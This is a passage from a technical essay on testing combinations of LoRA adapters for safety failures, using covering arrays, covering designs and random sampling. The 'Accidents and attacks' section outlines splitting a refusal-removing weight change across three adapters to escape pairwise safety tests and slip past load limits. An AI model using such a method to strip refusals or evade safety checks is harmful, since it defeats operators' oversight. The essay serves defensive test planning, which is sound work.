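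Some evidence suggests that losses of skill build up this way. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) merged one to five adapters that held the documents needed for each question. Answers were best with one adapter and got worse with each addition, even though all the adapters were relevant. The loss from a single pair can be too small to raise concern. *Mostly Reading* merged 200 pairs, grouped by how closely related their training documents were, and the average change in accuracy ranged from −1.6 to +0.1 points across the groups.

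Whether losses build up depends on the coefficients. The system in *LoRA on the Go* (2025) selects 20 adapters for each input and weights them by relevance, and its performance remained stable across benchmarks. Unrelated adapters received weights close to zero, which means that far fewer than 20 had much effect. The result is reassuring for systems that weight adapters this way, but it doesn't show that combining 20 adapters at full strength would be safe.

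A third adapter may also mask a failure caused by two others, even if it has nothing to do with safety. This can't happen in the branch example, where the faulty code runs whenever its two conditions are true, so any test that includes both will reveal the fault. But if a system averages its adapters, adding a third to a pair reduces each coefficient from one half to one third. For small weight changes, the interaction between the original two is proportional to the product of their coefficients, so it falls to 4/9 of its previous size. That could be enough to turn a failure into a pass, while a user who later loads only the original two adapters gets the full effect.

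### The case for testing pairs anyway

Pairs may still cause most failures if the weight changes are small. In the two-layer model used earlier, each pair term was a product of two weight changes. With a third layer, and a third adapter whose changes are R₁, R₂ and R₃, three-way effects come from terms such as R₃Q₂P₁, which are products of three small changes. Halving all the coefficients cuts these effects to an eighth, compared with a quarter for the leading pair interactions, so the three-way effects become negligible when the adapters are small enough.

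How small three-way effects must be for pair effects to outweigh them depends partly on the number of adapters, because the number of triples grows faster than the number of pairs. Three adapters contain three pairs and one triple, eight contain 28 pairs and 56 triples, and 20 contain 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. If all the effects act in the same direction, three-way effects among 20 adapters must be less than a sixth the size of pair effects for the pairs to have the larger total effect.

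*Watch Where You Linearize* (Hidekel and Raviv, 2026) provides some evidence on how the size of a weight change matters, though mostly from image classifiers with all their weights fine-tuned. Hidekel and Raviv took a model trained for one task and used the initial slope of its outputs to predict the effect of adding a second task's weight change. When they added the change at a fifth of full strength, the predicted accuracy was off by 0.13 points on average, compared with 0.26 for a forecast of no change. At full strength, the error was 2.38 points. For complete merges of six tasks, it was between 3.5 and 11.8 points, depending on the merging method. The simplest approximation therefore often doesn't work for full-strength merges.

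When Hidekel and Raviv shifted the model by a mixture of other tasks' weight changes before measuring the slope, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual changes fell from 0.95 to 0.67. Other tasks can therefore alter how the second task affects the first. But the shift combines ordinary pair interactions with any three-way effect, so we can't tell from this result how large the three-way effect is.

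Other results favour the simpler view. One set of slopes, measured around a single merge, ranked all 57 combinations of two or more of the six tasks by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.88. *SimMerge* (2026) describes a program that learns from two-model merges which merging method to use. Without further training, the program also chose better merges of three and four models than the methods it was compared with. Both results suggest that simpler measurements can predict much of what happens in larger merges. However, they concern average performance, and a method can rank averages well while missing the rare combination that fails badly.

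Measuring the three-way effect directly would settle more. In the notation already used for pairs, it is

S₁₂₃ − S₁₂ − S₁₃ − S₂₃ + S₁ + S₂ + S₃ − S₀

or whatever remains after removing the separate effects and the pair interactions. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) uses the same idea to analyse how a language model's internal activations depend on three variables in a prompt. In the table of invented rates, pool 1 has a three-way effect of zero, since its pairs predict the full set's 10 per cent exactly. The pairs in pool 2 predict 5 per cent for the full set, and the measured 12 leaves a three-way effect of 7 points.

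No published study appears to have measured three-way interaction between adapters. Zhu and colleagues measured interaction using grids that combined only two adapters at a time. The amount of testing required may be part of the reason, as each triple requires eight configurations. If failure rates run from 10 per cent for the base model to 40 per cent with all three adapters, and each configuration receives 200 separate requests, the 95 per cent margin of error on the interaction estimate is about 17 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 5 points would take nearly 18,000 responses for one triple.

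The nearest comparison is with forecasting models built from interchangeable parts, for which *Beyond Holistic Models* (2026) reports statistically significant effects for 30 of 54 pairs of components and 58 of 66 triples. Statistically significant effects can still be small. The components' separate effects explained 27.3 per cent of the variation in performance, and adding pairs raised this only to 32.6 per cent, leaving about two-thirds unexplained. These components are also design choices made before training, whereas adapters are weight changes added afterwards. The result therefore shows that three-way effects can be common in machine learning, but not how large they are for adapters.

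### Accidents and attacks

The failures discussed so far are unintentional. Enough tests of ordinary adapters could establish how often such failures need two, three or more components. Those frequencies would be a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker can look for rare failures or create new ones.

Kuhn and colleagues tested 752 of a network simulator's 31,457,280 configurations and found 14 that could deadlock, meaning that the network stops because its parts are waiting for each other. They rated the risk of an accidental deadlock as low and the risk from an attacker as much higher, because an attacker would be looking for one. Their estimate of the accidental risk is too low because it divides the 14 deadlocks by all 31 million configurations, although they tested only 752. The same number of random tests produced between 10 and 13 deadlocks on average, a rate of more than 1 per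 cent. They are still right about attackers, since even a very rare failure is dangerous if someone can find it and trigger it at will.

An attacker who creates the adapters can also choose how many of them a failure needs. Ding's adapters, which pass a safety test separately and fail it together, show that such failures can be built. If the attacker knows that an operator tests all pairs, the obvious response is to spread the attack over three adapters. Because weight changes add, an attacker can split a rank-12 change that removes refusals into three rank-4 adapters whose sum restores it exactly. Two of the three might already weaken refusals enough to fail a test, so the attacker would have to check the pairs and perhaps retrain the adapters. The denial-of-service figures are not reassuring here, because they cover programmers' mistakes that attackers could exploit, not faults designed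 to escape testing.

A high-strength failure is harder for an attacker to trigger because someone has to load every part. The attacker could make this more likely by publishing the adapters as a recommended bundle. An operator can limit strength directly by never applying more than three adapters at once, which rules out failures that need four, whether accidental or planted. But the server counts each uploaded file as one adapter, so a user who merges three adapters into one file uses only one of the three places.

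## Pairwise and higher-order coverage

A tester can cover every pair of adapters without running a separate test for each pair, because a configuration with several adapters contains several pairs. Software engineers combine tests this way using tables called covering arrays. These reduce the number of tests just as much for adapters as for other software if every configuration fills the same slots, but most of the reduction disappears if users can load any small set of adapters from a large pool.

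### A covering array in full

A set of tests has t-way coverage if every combination of t settings occurs in at least one test. Pairwise coverage is the case t = 2. In a covering array, each row is a test and each column is a factor, such as the language adapter, that takes one of several values.

*Genetic Algorithms for Redundancy in Interaction Testing* (Dougherty, 2020) gives an array of nine tests for software that must work with three browsers, three operating systems, three connections and three printers. The same array works for a system with three possible adapters for each of four slots.

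| Test | Language | Subject | Format | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Portuguese | law | letter | formal |
| 2 | Portuguese | medicine | list | friendly |
| 3 | Portuguese | finance | table | terse |
| 4 | Hindi | law | list | terse |
| 5 | Hindi | finance | letter | friendly |
| 6 | Hindi | medicine | table | formal |
| 7 | Polish | law | table | friendly |
| 8 | Polish | medicine | letter | terse |
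| 9 | Polish | finance | list | formal |

This system has 81 configurations and 54 pairs of adapters from different slots. Each test contains six pairs, so nine tests can cover all 54 pairs exactly once. Such a set of tests is called an orthogonal array. It covers every pair in the fewest possible tests, but it doesn't exist for every combination of factors and values.

The nine tests contain only 36 of the 108 possible triples. If the Portuguese, law and list adapters fail only when all three are active, these tests will miss the failure.

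### Building an array with IPOG

*IPOG* (Lei, Kacker and colleagues, 2007) describes a widely used algorithm for building covering arrays with any number of factors and values. The algorithm starts with t factors and writes a test for every combination of their values. Then it adds the remaining factors one at a time, each in two stages. In horizontal growth, it gives each existing test in turn the value of the new factor that covers the most missing combinations. In vertical growth, it adds tests for whatever combinations are still missing.

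A small example in NIST's *Pairwise Testing and Beyond* has two factors with two values each and one with three. Suppose these are language (Portuguese or Hindi), subject (law or medicine) and tone (formal, friendly or terse). For pairwise coverage, the algorithm starts with the four combinations of language and subject, then adds a column for tone.

The first test, Portuguese and law, gets the formal tone. For the second, Portuguese and medicine, the algorithm picks friendly because it adds two new pairs. Formal would add only one, since it has already occurred with Portuguese. Hindi and law get terse, and Hindi and medicine get formal. The four pairs still missing are Portuguese with terse, medicine with terse, Hindi with friendly and law with friendly. Two more tests cover them, one with Portuguese, medicine and terse, and one with Hindi, law and friendly. This makes six tests for a system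 with 12 configurations.

Higher-order coverage works the same way. Lei and colleagues' example covers every three-way combination of values for three on/off factors and one factor with three values. The algorithm begins with eight tests and ends with 14. The last two leave the first factor blank because any value will do, and a tester could fill such blanks with the most popular adapter. The smallest possible array has 12 tests, so the algorithm doesn't always produce the smallest one. But it handles almost any system and always produces the same tests from the same input, so an outside auditor can regenerate them.

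The number of tests needed grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of factors. Lei and colleagues mention a system of 20 factors with ten values each, which has 10²⁰ configurations. As few as 180 tests cover every pair of values.

### Excluding invalid configurations

Some combinations can't occur. An adapter may fail to run on one of the compressed base models, or the server may block two particular adapters from loading together. Testers write these restrictions as constraints, and a test is valid only if it satisfies all of them. Pairwise coverage then means that every pair possible in a valid configuration appears in at least one valid test.

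Deleting invalid tests from a finished array doesn't achieve this. Suppose the server doesn't allow the Hindi and list adapters from the table above to be combined. Test 4 is then invalid, but it is also the only test of Hindi with law, Hindi with terse, law with list, law with terse and list with terse. Restoring those five pairs after deleting it takes two new tests, one with Hindi and a different format and one with lists and a different language. The total rises to ten, even though the rule reduces the number of valid configurations.

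A generator that supports constraints avoids the problem by applying them as it builds each test. NIST says this feature is part of what makes IPOG practical for industry. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a rule about operating systems, browsers and networks excludes two of 36 configurations, and nine tests cover every valid pair of values in the other 34.

Constraints can also imply further constraints. If adapter A requires B and B requires C, then A also requires C, and a test generator that overlooks this will search for a valid test with A but not C, which doesn't exist. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that finding the smallest pairwise test set is easy for on/off factors but becomes NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, once some pairs are forbidden. Practical tools therefore aim for a small test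 set that may not be the smallest.

For safety tests, a mistaken constraint is worse than a few extra tests. If an operator's guidelines forbid a pair but the server will still load it, a constraint based on the guidelines leaves that pair untested. Constraints should exclude only combinations that the software blocks.

### Coverage of the slot system

The larger slot system has four slots of 12 adapters, three versions of the base model and four router settings. Any two slots have 12 × 12 = 144 possible pairs of adapters, and each test can cover only one of them, so pairwise coverage needs at least 144 tests. For t-way coverage, Qin and colleagues note that the minimum number of tests is at least the product of the t largest factor sizes.

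| Coverage | Tests needed, at least | Share of all configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Single settings | 12 | 0.005% |
| Pairs | 144 | 0.06% |
| Triples | 1,728 | 0.7% |
| Four-way | 20,736 | 8.3% |
| Five-way | 82,944 | 33% |
| All six factors | 248,832 | 100% |

The figures for pairs and triples are attainable, because combining orthogonal arrays for three-value and four-value factors gives designs with exactly 144 and 1,728 tests. IPOG may need more tests. At 200 prompts per test, pairwise coverage takes 28,800 responses, while testing every configuration takes about 50 million.

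This very large reduction relies on the assumption that only a few components are needed to trigger a failure. NIST calls five-way or six-way coverage "pseudo exhaustive" because no failure in its software studies needed more than six conditions. That is useful for a program with hundreds of options. A system with only six factors gains much less, because five-way coverage requires a third of all configurations and six-way coverage requires all of them. The practical choice for this system is between covering pairs and covering triples. The 144 pairwise tests contain 576 of the 6,912 possible triples of adapters, or one in 12.

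### When most of the pool is off

The free-choice system, in which users can activate up to three of 48 adapters, has no slots. A covering array can represent it by treating each adapter as a factor with two values, on and off. Pairwise coverage then requires four states for every pair of adapters: both on, both off, and each on without the other.

This needs remarkably few tests. Serra and colleagues give the exact rule, which is that N tests can cover at most

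C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉)

factors. Here ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Eight tests are enough for 35 adapters and nine for 56, so the pool of 48 needs nine. A pool of 10,000 needs only 17.

Those tests are nearly useless for adapters because they load too many at once. Users rarely combine even six adapters, and the free-choice system allows at most three. In the standard construction, one of the nine tests loads all 48 adapters and the others load 18 on average. Any design with nine tests must load at least 17 adapters in some test, because nine tests with at most 16 adapters each would cover at most 9 × 120 = 1,080 of the 1,128 pairs in the pool.

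Merging all 48 adapters at full strength could also make the model produce gibberish. It would then pass the safety test because it couldn't comply with harmful requests, even if some pairs of adapters were dangerous. If the merged model fails the test, the cause could be any of the 1,128 pairs or any larger combination.

The right tool for this system is a covering design. Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik (1995), in *New constructions for covering designs*, define it as a family of k-member sets, chosen from a pool of v, in which every group of t members appears together in at least one set. *Generalized covering designs and clique coverings* (2010) treats covering designs and covering arrays as special cases of one structure, and distinguishes them by their rows, which list a value for every factor in a covering array but are plain sets in a covering design. For adapters, each set lists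 the active adapters, and all others are off.

With three active adapters per test, covering every pair of 48 adapters takes a minimum of 384 tests. Each adapter has 47 possible partners and is paired with two of them in each test, so it must appear in at least 24 tests. That makes 48 × 24 = 1,152 appearances, which fill 384 tests at three per test. Dividing the 1,128 pairs by the three covered in each test gives 376, which is too low because 47 is odd and every adapter therefore has to repeat a partner.

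Fort and Hedlund (1958), in *Minimal Coverings of Pairs by Triples*, found the exact minimum number of three-adapter sets needed to cover every pair, for every pool size. As Schonheim restates their result, a pool of n adapters needs n²/6 sets when n is a multiple of six, with small corrections otherwise.

| Adapters in the pool | Pairs | Tests of three adapters that cover all pairs |
|---|---|---|
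| 48 | 1,128 | 384 |
| 49 | 1,176 | 392 |
| 958 | 458,403 | 152,961 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 16,666,667 |

A test of three adapters contains three pairs, so it can reduce the number of tests needed to cover every pair by at most a factor of three. For the pool of 10,000, at 200 prompts per test, the number of responses falls from 10 billion to about 3.3 billion. Three-way coverage gets no such reduction because each test contains only one triple, so covering the 17,296 triples in the pool of 48 takes 17,296 tests.

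In a test of three adapters, the third can mask a failure caused by the other two. Testing the 1,128 pairs separately avoids this but takes 225,600 responses instead of 76,800, about three times as many. For a small pool, the clearer evidence may well justify the extra responses, though testing only pairs leaves all the triples untested, while the covering design tests 384 of them.

Larger tests would cover every pair in fewer tests. If the server allowed six adapters at once, the lower bound given by Gordon and colleagues would fall to 80 tests for pairs and 904 for triples. But the system would have over 14 million configurations, and each test would give less information about any one pair. Testers can take ready-made designs from the online database *Covering Designs*, which collects good ones for pools of up to 100 and sets of up to 25. Over a hundred people have contributed to it.

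Some systems fall between the two cases. Suppose an operator keeps the four slots of 12 but lets users fill only three at a time. With the base model and router fixed, there are 864 possible pairs and each test covers three, so pairwise coverage needs at least 288 tests, twice the minimum when all four slots are full. *Covering Arrays with Row Limit* (2012) introduces a family of designs in which each test uses only some of the factors.

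If the base model is added as a factor with three versions, 384 tests are still enough to run every pair of adapters together and every adapter on every version. However, this pairwise coverage doesn't guarantee that a given pair of adapters runs on all three versions. That would require testing every three-way combination of two adapters and a base model version, which takes 1,152 tests.

### Adding an adapter to the pool

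Adding a 49th adapter to the free-choice system creates 48 new pairs. Each test can combine the new adapter with two old ones, so at least 24 tests are needed. The tester can cover all the new pairs in 24 tests by dividing the old adapters into groups of two and adding the new one to each group. This is a simple case of a method that Gordon and colleagues describe for extending one covering design with another.

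The total is now 408 tests, 16 more than the minimum for a pool of 49. Starting again with the optimal design would mean running many new tests to save 16 that are already finished. A new adapter needs fewer tests in the slot system. A thirteenth language adapter needs only 12 to cover its pairs and 144 to cover its triples. The 12 tests include one for each subject, with the formats, tones, base models and router settings spread across them.

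At 200 prompts per test, 24 tests require 4,800 responses, which is manageable for an operator who reviews each adapter before adding it. In a pool of 10,000, one new adapter needs 5,000 tests and a million responses. A public site that accepts many uploads a day couldn't keep up. An update to the base model requires even more testing, since the tester has to repeat the whole design.

### Covering less, or covering more than once

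When full coverage needs too many tests, a tester can accept some gaps. In *Partial Covering Arrays*, Sarkar, Colbourn and colleagues (2016) calculated how far this reduces the number of tests. For a system with 1,000 factors of four values each, their formulas guarantee that about 1,470 tests can cover every combination of values for any three factors. If 1 per cent of the sets of three factors may miss some combinations, about 560 tests are enough, and this figure doesn't depend on the number of factors.

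Free-choice adapters don't benefit in this way. Each test adds at most three pairs whether it comes early or late in the plan, so covering 90 per cent of the pairs in the pool of 48 still takes at least 339 tests, while covering all of them takes 384. Stopping at 90 per cent saves about 12 per cent of the tests and leaves up to 112 pairs untested.

The share of combinations that a test set covers is still a useful measure of its quality. Qin and colleagues compared 295,624 test sets for open-source programs and found that this share was a valid predictor of how many faults a set detected. They studied ordinary software, with faults that a test either triggers or doesn't.

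Adapters have noisier results, which is a reason to cover each pair more than once. Under the earlier pass mark, a configuration with a true harmful-compliance rate of 6 per cent passes about a third of the time. A bad pair tested in two such configurations escapes both tests about one time in nine. Unlike running more prompts on the same configuration, repeated coverage can combine the pair with a different third adapter each time, so a single adapter is less likely to mask the failure.

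Covering every pair of settings several times can take fewer tests than running a covering array several times. Dougherty's example is the Unix sort command, which has 18 on/off options. Eight tests cover every pair of settings once. Running them five times would take 40 tests, but a design made to cover each pair five times needs only 27. With a limit of three active adapters, the reduction is again small. Covering each pair in the pool of 48 twice takes 752 tests, only 16 fewer than two complete runs.

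More tests also produce more false alarms. If every configuration has a true rate of 3 per cent, which is harmless, about 15 of the 384 tests would fail by chance, as would about 30 of 752 tests.

### Finding the combination that failed

A failed test in a covering array doesn't show what caused the failure. If test 4 fails in the array of nine, any of its six pairs could be the cause, and none of them occurs in any other test. Some arrays include extra tests to identify it.

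In a locating array, no two pairs occur in exactly the same tests, so if one pair is faulty, the tester can identify it from which tests fail. A detecting array meets the stricter condition that every non-faulty pair occurs in at least one test without the faulty one. That test passes, which rules out the non-faulty pair. Jin, Shi and Tsuchiya (2021) explain that the stricter condition helps when there are more faulty pairs than the tester assumed. A locating array can then lead to the wrong conclusion, but a detecting array never leads the tester to rule out a faulty pair.

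In a comparison on a shopping app with 72 configurations, the covering array has 13 tests, the locating array 19 and the detecting array 24. Detecting arrays have also been adapted to systems with constraints, where some combinations can't be tested and some pairs may be impossible to tell apart.

Noise is a problem for these arrays too, because a single wrong verdict changes the pattern. Dougherty, Green and Kim (2023), in *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, therefore require a minimum separation: the sets of tests for any two suspects must differ in at least a chosen number of tests. They also show why most earlier methods could locate only one fault. A system of 20 factors with three values each has 1,710 pairs of settings. Two faults could be any of 1,461,195 combinations of those pairs, and checking that every two combinations leave different patterns takes over a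 trillion comparisons.

For adapters, following up on failures usually takes fewer tests than a locating design. When a test of three adapters fails, the tester can run its three pairs separately. With the 15 or so false alarms expected from 384 tests, this adds about 45 tests, bringing the total to roughly 430. A locating design for the same pool needs at least 564, because each test can contain at most one pair that appears in no other test. The larger design makes sense mainly if the tester has to fix the whole plan in advance, for example because an outside laboratory will run it.

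All these methods assume that a test fails exactly when it contains a faulty combination. A masking adapter violates that assumption, and so does a failure that builds up from many small effects. In the second case, all three pairs may pass because no single pair causes the failure.

### What counts as a pair

The guarantee of pairwise coverage depends on how the tester divides the system into factors. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured how much this matters for models that answer questions about images. They altered each image in five ways, such as blurring it, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each alteration had four strengths, which gave 20 versions of the image, 20 of the question and 400 combinations. They ran all 400 for 1,500 questions on four models, so they could check what any smaller set of tests would have missed.

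If a tester treats the image version and the question version as two factors with 20 values each, pairwise coverage requires all 400 combinations. If the tester instead uses four factors (the type and strength of the image change, and the type and strength of the question change), pairwise coverage takes only 25 tests. Both test sets are pairwise, but the second includes only one in 16 of the combinations that a user might send.

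To find failures caused by combinations, Wan and Wang kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and with each single change. Qwen2.5-VL had 540 such questions and failed 28.7 per cent of them under at least one of the 400 combinations. Qwen3-VL failed 25.8 per cent of its 658. In one case, slight blurring and mild character errors each left the correct answer, "Black", unchanged, but together they changed it to "Brown". Only four of the 16 combinations of strengths for those two changes caused a failure.

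The pairwise arrays found an average of 53 per cent of the affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 57 per cent for Qwen3-VL, across 64 arrays. Starting with the strongest alterations found 65 and 68 per cent with the same number of tests, beating even the best of the 64 arrays. Ordering the tests by where the other three models had failed found about 80 per cent for both. The pairwise arrays did relatively badly because the failures depended on particular values of all four factors, while the arrays ensured only that each pair of values from different factors appeared together in at least one test.

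A tester who only needs a low average error rate could accept the missed cases, but one who wants to rule out any failure could not. Across all the questions that Wan and Wang kept, the Qwen models failed fewer than 0.6 per cent of the combined tests, so the average error rate would be very low with or without the missed cases. But the failures were spread over more than a quarter of the questions, and about 90 per cent recurred when Wan and Wang reran the failed tests.

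The same choice arises with adapter strengths. Suppose each adapter in the slot system can run at four strengths. If adapter and strength are separate factors, the minimum for pairwise coverage remains 144 tests. These tests include every pair of language and subject adapters, but a given pair might be tested only with one adapter at a quarter of its strength. Treating each combination of adapter and strength as one value gives 48 values per slot and raises the minimum to 48 × 48 = 2,304 tests.

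Prompts can also be factors. Adding three prompt formats to the slot system leaves the minimum at 144 tests, but each pair of adapters may then occur in only one format, and that format can hide an interaction. Running every pair in every format takes at least 432 tests.

No list of factors can include everything that users might ask. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that earlier combinatorial methods for deep learning aim for diverse inputs and coverage but don't model how interactions affect behaviour. Covering a pair means running it on some prompts, which may not include the one that would reveal a failure. If two adapters fail together only on a type of request that makes up 0.5 per cent of harmful requests, a random sample of 200 harmful requests has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of that type. If the sample contains one, the pair still passes, because a single harmful answer is well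 below the failure threshold of 11.

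## Random, diverse and usage-weighted samples

A covering design fixes in advance which configurations to test. Testers can also draw configurations at random, which takes almost no planning and lets them answer questions they couldn't answer with a covering design.

In uniform sampling, every valid configuration has the same chance of selection, so the share of failures in the sample estimates the share of all valid configurations that fail. In usage-weighted sampling, a configuration's chance of selection is proportional to how often users request it, so the share of failures estimates how often users will encounter a failure. Diversity-seeking sampling picks configurations that differ as much as possible from each other, to check for faults with few tests. The share of failures in a diverse sample doesn't estimate anything in particular.

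Qin and colleagues used a typical diversity-seeking method. For each new test, it generates 30 random candidates and counts the factors on which each one differs from the most similar test already in the set. It keeps the candidate with the highest count.

For adapters, uniform and usage-weighted samples differ greatly. The table shows the expected make-up of 384 tests of the free-choice system, which has 48 adapters and allows up to three at once. The usage-weighted figures are based on the shares from the image-generation service described earlier, where 1.6 per cent of requests combined adapters.

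| Active adapters | Uniform sample | Usage-weighted sample |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 298 |
| One | 1 | 79 |
| Two or more | 383 | 6 |

The uniform sample includes very few cases of the base model alone or with a single adapter, which together account for over 98 per cent of requests, while the usage-weighted sample has few combinations.

How a tester selects tests also limits what a clean result can show. Bernot, Bouaziz and Legall (1997) point out that if randomly drawn tests all pass, they support a numerical estimate of reliability under the distribution they came from. Tests chosen by a fixed rule support only a qualitative judgement, which depends on how much confidence the rule deserves. If all 384 tests in a covering design pass, the tester knows that every pair has run in at least one passing test, but can't use this to estimate a failure rate for users.

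### How much a random sample covers

Suppose each test loads three adapters drawn at random from the pool of 48. A given pair occurs in 46 of the 17,296 triples, or one in 376, so the chance that N tests include it is

1 − (1 − 1/376)^N

A random sample of 384 tests, the number in the covering design, has a 64 per cent chance of including any given pair and leaves about 406 of the 1,128 pairs untested. Raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 1,125 tests, which still leave out about 56 pairs. A 95 per cent chance of including every pair takes about 3,760 tests, nearly ten times as many as the covering design.

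Choosing diverse triples helps here, because two triples that share at most one adapter have no pair in common. At best, 368 triples repeat no pair and cover 1,104 of the 1,128 pairs. Choosing from 30 random candidates at a time would cover fewer.

The covering design has no such advantage over a random sample for failures that need three adapters. It contains 384 of the 17,296 triples, or 2.2 per cent, and a random sample of the same size contains almost as many, with a few lost to repeats. In the slot system, the 144 pairwise tests have an 8.3 per cent chance of including a given triple of adapters, compared with 8.0 per cent for 144 random tests.

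Random sampling can also cover pairs about as well as pairwise testing, but only in some systems. The table gives the chance that a random sample as large as the smallest pairwise test set includes a given pair. For on/off factors, a pair means two particular settings, such as one option on and another off.

| System | Tests | Chance of including a given pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 on/off factors | 4 | 68% |
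| 48 on/off factors | 9 | 92% |
| 10,000 on/off factors | 17 | 99% |
| 48 adapters, three active | 384 | 64% |
| 10,000 adapters, three active | 16,666,667 | 63% |

With on/off factors, a random test has a one in four chance of containing any given pair of settings, however many factors there are. The smallest pairwise set grows slowly as factors are added, so a random sample of the same size also grows and becomes more likely to contain any given pair. With free-choice adapters, a larger pool makes each pair rarer in proportion to the extra tests, so the chance that the random sample contains a given pair stays close to 1 − 1/e, or 63 per cent.

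*Formal Analysis of the Probability of Interaction Fault Detection Using Random Testing* (Arcuri and Briand, 2012) proves that, when software features combine freely, random testing converges on the effectiveness of combinatorial testing as the number of features increases. Random testing also guarantees a minimum chance of detecting a fault at any interaction strength, even when the budget is too small for full coverage. When there are constraints between features, however, random testing can be arbitrarily worse than combinatorial testing, because a rule can leave a faulty pair possible in only a handful of valid configurations.

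In experiments, the gap is usually moderate. *Combinatorial testing, random testing, and adaptive random testing* reports differences of 10 to 30 per cent in hitting failure-causing combinations when the tests cover combinations of exactly the size needed to trigger the failure. Choosing diverse tests can work much better than plain random testing, but the improvement depends on the implementation.

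### JHipster, a system tested in full

Researchers can compare sampling methods properly only if they know every fault in a system. In *Test them all, is it worth it?*, Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017) looked for every fault in one version of JHipster, an open-source program that generates web applications from a list of options such as the database, login method and build tool. They generated and tested all 26,256 configurations, which took 80 machines four nights, after eight person-months of preparation.

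Of these configurations, 9,376 (35.7 per cent) failed. Six interaction faults explained all but 242 of the failures, and the researchers attributed the rest to the test environment. Five of the faults arose from combining two options, and one from combining four. The most common fault, between the MariaDB database and the Gradle build tool, broke 3,519 configurations, while the least common, between the MongoDB database and social network login, broke 128.

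The four-option fault broke 1,468 configurations, over 11 times as many as the rarest two-option fault. A fault that needs more components can therefore be easier to find. Some four-way combinations are common because JHipster's options have few values. Some pairs are rare because of its constraints. For example, only one type of application allows social login.

With the full results, Halin and colleagues could count how many of the six faults any sample would have found. The random and diversity-seeking figures are averages over 100 samples.

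| Tests | Systematic coverage | Random | Diversity-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 (single settings) | 2.18 | 2.14 |
| 12 | – | 2.70 | 2.82 |
| 41 | 5 (pairs) | 4.49 | 4.70 |
| 126 | 6 (triples) | 5.28 | 4.66 |
| 374 | 6 (four-way) | 5.58 | 4.62 |

The 41 pairwise tests presumably missed only the four-option fault, since pairwise coverage guarantees finding the other five. The 126 three-way tests also found the four-option fault, but by luck, because they contain only some of the four-way combinations.

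Random samples did nearly as well as systematic ones. Much of their shortfall at 126 tests comes from the MongoDB fault, which a random sample of that size has only a 46 per cent chance of catching. This is a modest example of the effect of constraints.

Diversity-seeking samples stopped improving after 41 tests, and at 374 tests they found about one fewer fault than random samples. The method probably kept selecting similar kinds of configuration, though Halin and colleagues don't establish the cause. They recommend diversity-seeking samples for budgets of 12 to 19 tests, but the evidence is thin because the difference in faults found at 12 tests could easily be due to chance.

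At 12 tests, the diverse samples contained more failing configurations, 4.9 on average compared with 4.3. But many failures can share one cause. When the researchers tested every valid configuration with as many or as few options on as possible, 190 of the 574 tests failed, because of only two faults. Testers therefore need to count faults if they want to repair the system, but to find out how often it breaks, they need to count failures and weight them by use.

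JHipster's developers tested 12 configurations of their own after every change, and all 12 passed. A uniform random sample of 12 would have included at least one failure 99.5 per cent of the time. The developers had chosen popular options, partly using anonymous data that users agreed to send, so their tests were roughly a usage-weighted sample. Fewer than 20 per cent of installations used Gradle, which is involved in the most common fault.

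The developers made this choice because they reasonably worried that a random sample might miss a fault in a very popular option, which would affect many people and force an emergency release. A fault in a rarely used option would do neither. Their 12 tests showed that some popular configurations worked, even though more than a third of all configurations failed. But the lead developer also saw the wide choice of technologies as JHipster's strength, and took failures seriously even in rarely used options.

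### Known faults in larger systems

Nobody can test every configuration of a system with thousands of options, so researchers use collections of known faults to compare sampling methods. In *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems*, Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues (2016) took 135 faults from 24 open-source C programs. For each of ten sampling methods, they checked whether the sample included a configuration in which the fault could appear. This can overstate how many faults a method would find, because a test can run the right configuration and still miss the fault.

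Random sampling found 124 of the 135 faults (92 per cent), using an average of 2.6 configurations per source file. All the t-way methods did slightly better, and five-way and six-way coverage found every fault. A method that needs much less testing, which tries one configuration with every option on and one with every option off, found about four-fifths. Most of the faults (83 per cent) depended on one or two options.

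These results ignore constraints. When Medeiros and colleagues added the Linux kernel's nearly 294,000 constraints, they could not generate a three-way test set. One attempt ran out of memory at 120 gigabytes. The pairwise tool they used finished, but it left out some valid pairs and missed faults that pairwise coverage should always find.

Only 24 per cent of the original random configurations satisfied the constraints, so the researchers discarded invalid ones until they had enough valid ones. They note that drawing uniform samples from a large, heavily constrained system is still a research problem. Sampling adapters is easy when the only rule is a limit of three, because a tester can pick three of the 48 at random.

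Testers may also not know every factor that matters. *An Empirical Comparison of Combinatorial Testing, Random Testing and Adaptive Random Testing* uses 1,683 scenarios, based on nine programs, to vary how much the tester knows about the parameters and constraints. With adapters, a tester who doesn't realise that prompt format matters may run an entire covering design in one format. A sample of real requests includes whatever formats people use, even those the tester didn't think to list.

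### Which coverage measures track fault detection

Testers usually have to judge a test set before they know what faults the system contains. Qin and colleagues compared coverage and diversity measures on eight programs and found that coverage predicts fault detection. They report results as R², the share of the variation in detection that a measure accounts for.

The best measure was the share of three-way combinations that a test set covers, with an average R² of 0.59 for both random and diversity-seeking sets. Pairwise coverage soon approaches 100 per cent, after which it can't distinguish good sets from better ones. There are so many combinations of four or more that small test sets all score low.

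The average combines programs with very different results. For random sets, R² ranged from 0.04 in one scenario based on gzip, a file-compression program, to 0.95 in one based on grep, a text-search program. The test sets contained between 2 and 50 tests. Larger sets cover more combinations and detect more faults, so some of the correlation is probably due to size alone.

Measures of diversity generally did worse. The average distance between tests had an R² of 0.03 for random sets and 0.47 for sets built to be diverse. A measure of how evenly the tests spread over the possible configurations had R² values closer to those of three-way coverage, at 0.53 and 0.57 respectively. These averages cover only the five smaller programs, because the calculation exceeded the 24-hour limit on the other three.

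For free-choice adapters, three-way coverage is a poor way to compare test sets. The covering design and 384 random triples both cover about 2.2 per cent of all triples, although the design includes every pair and the random sample misses over a third of them. Testers should report pair and triple coverage separately.

### Weighting by usage

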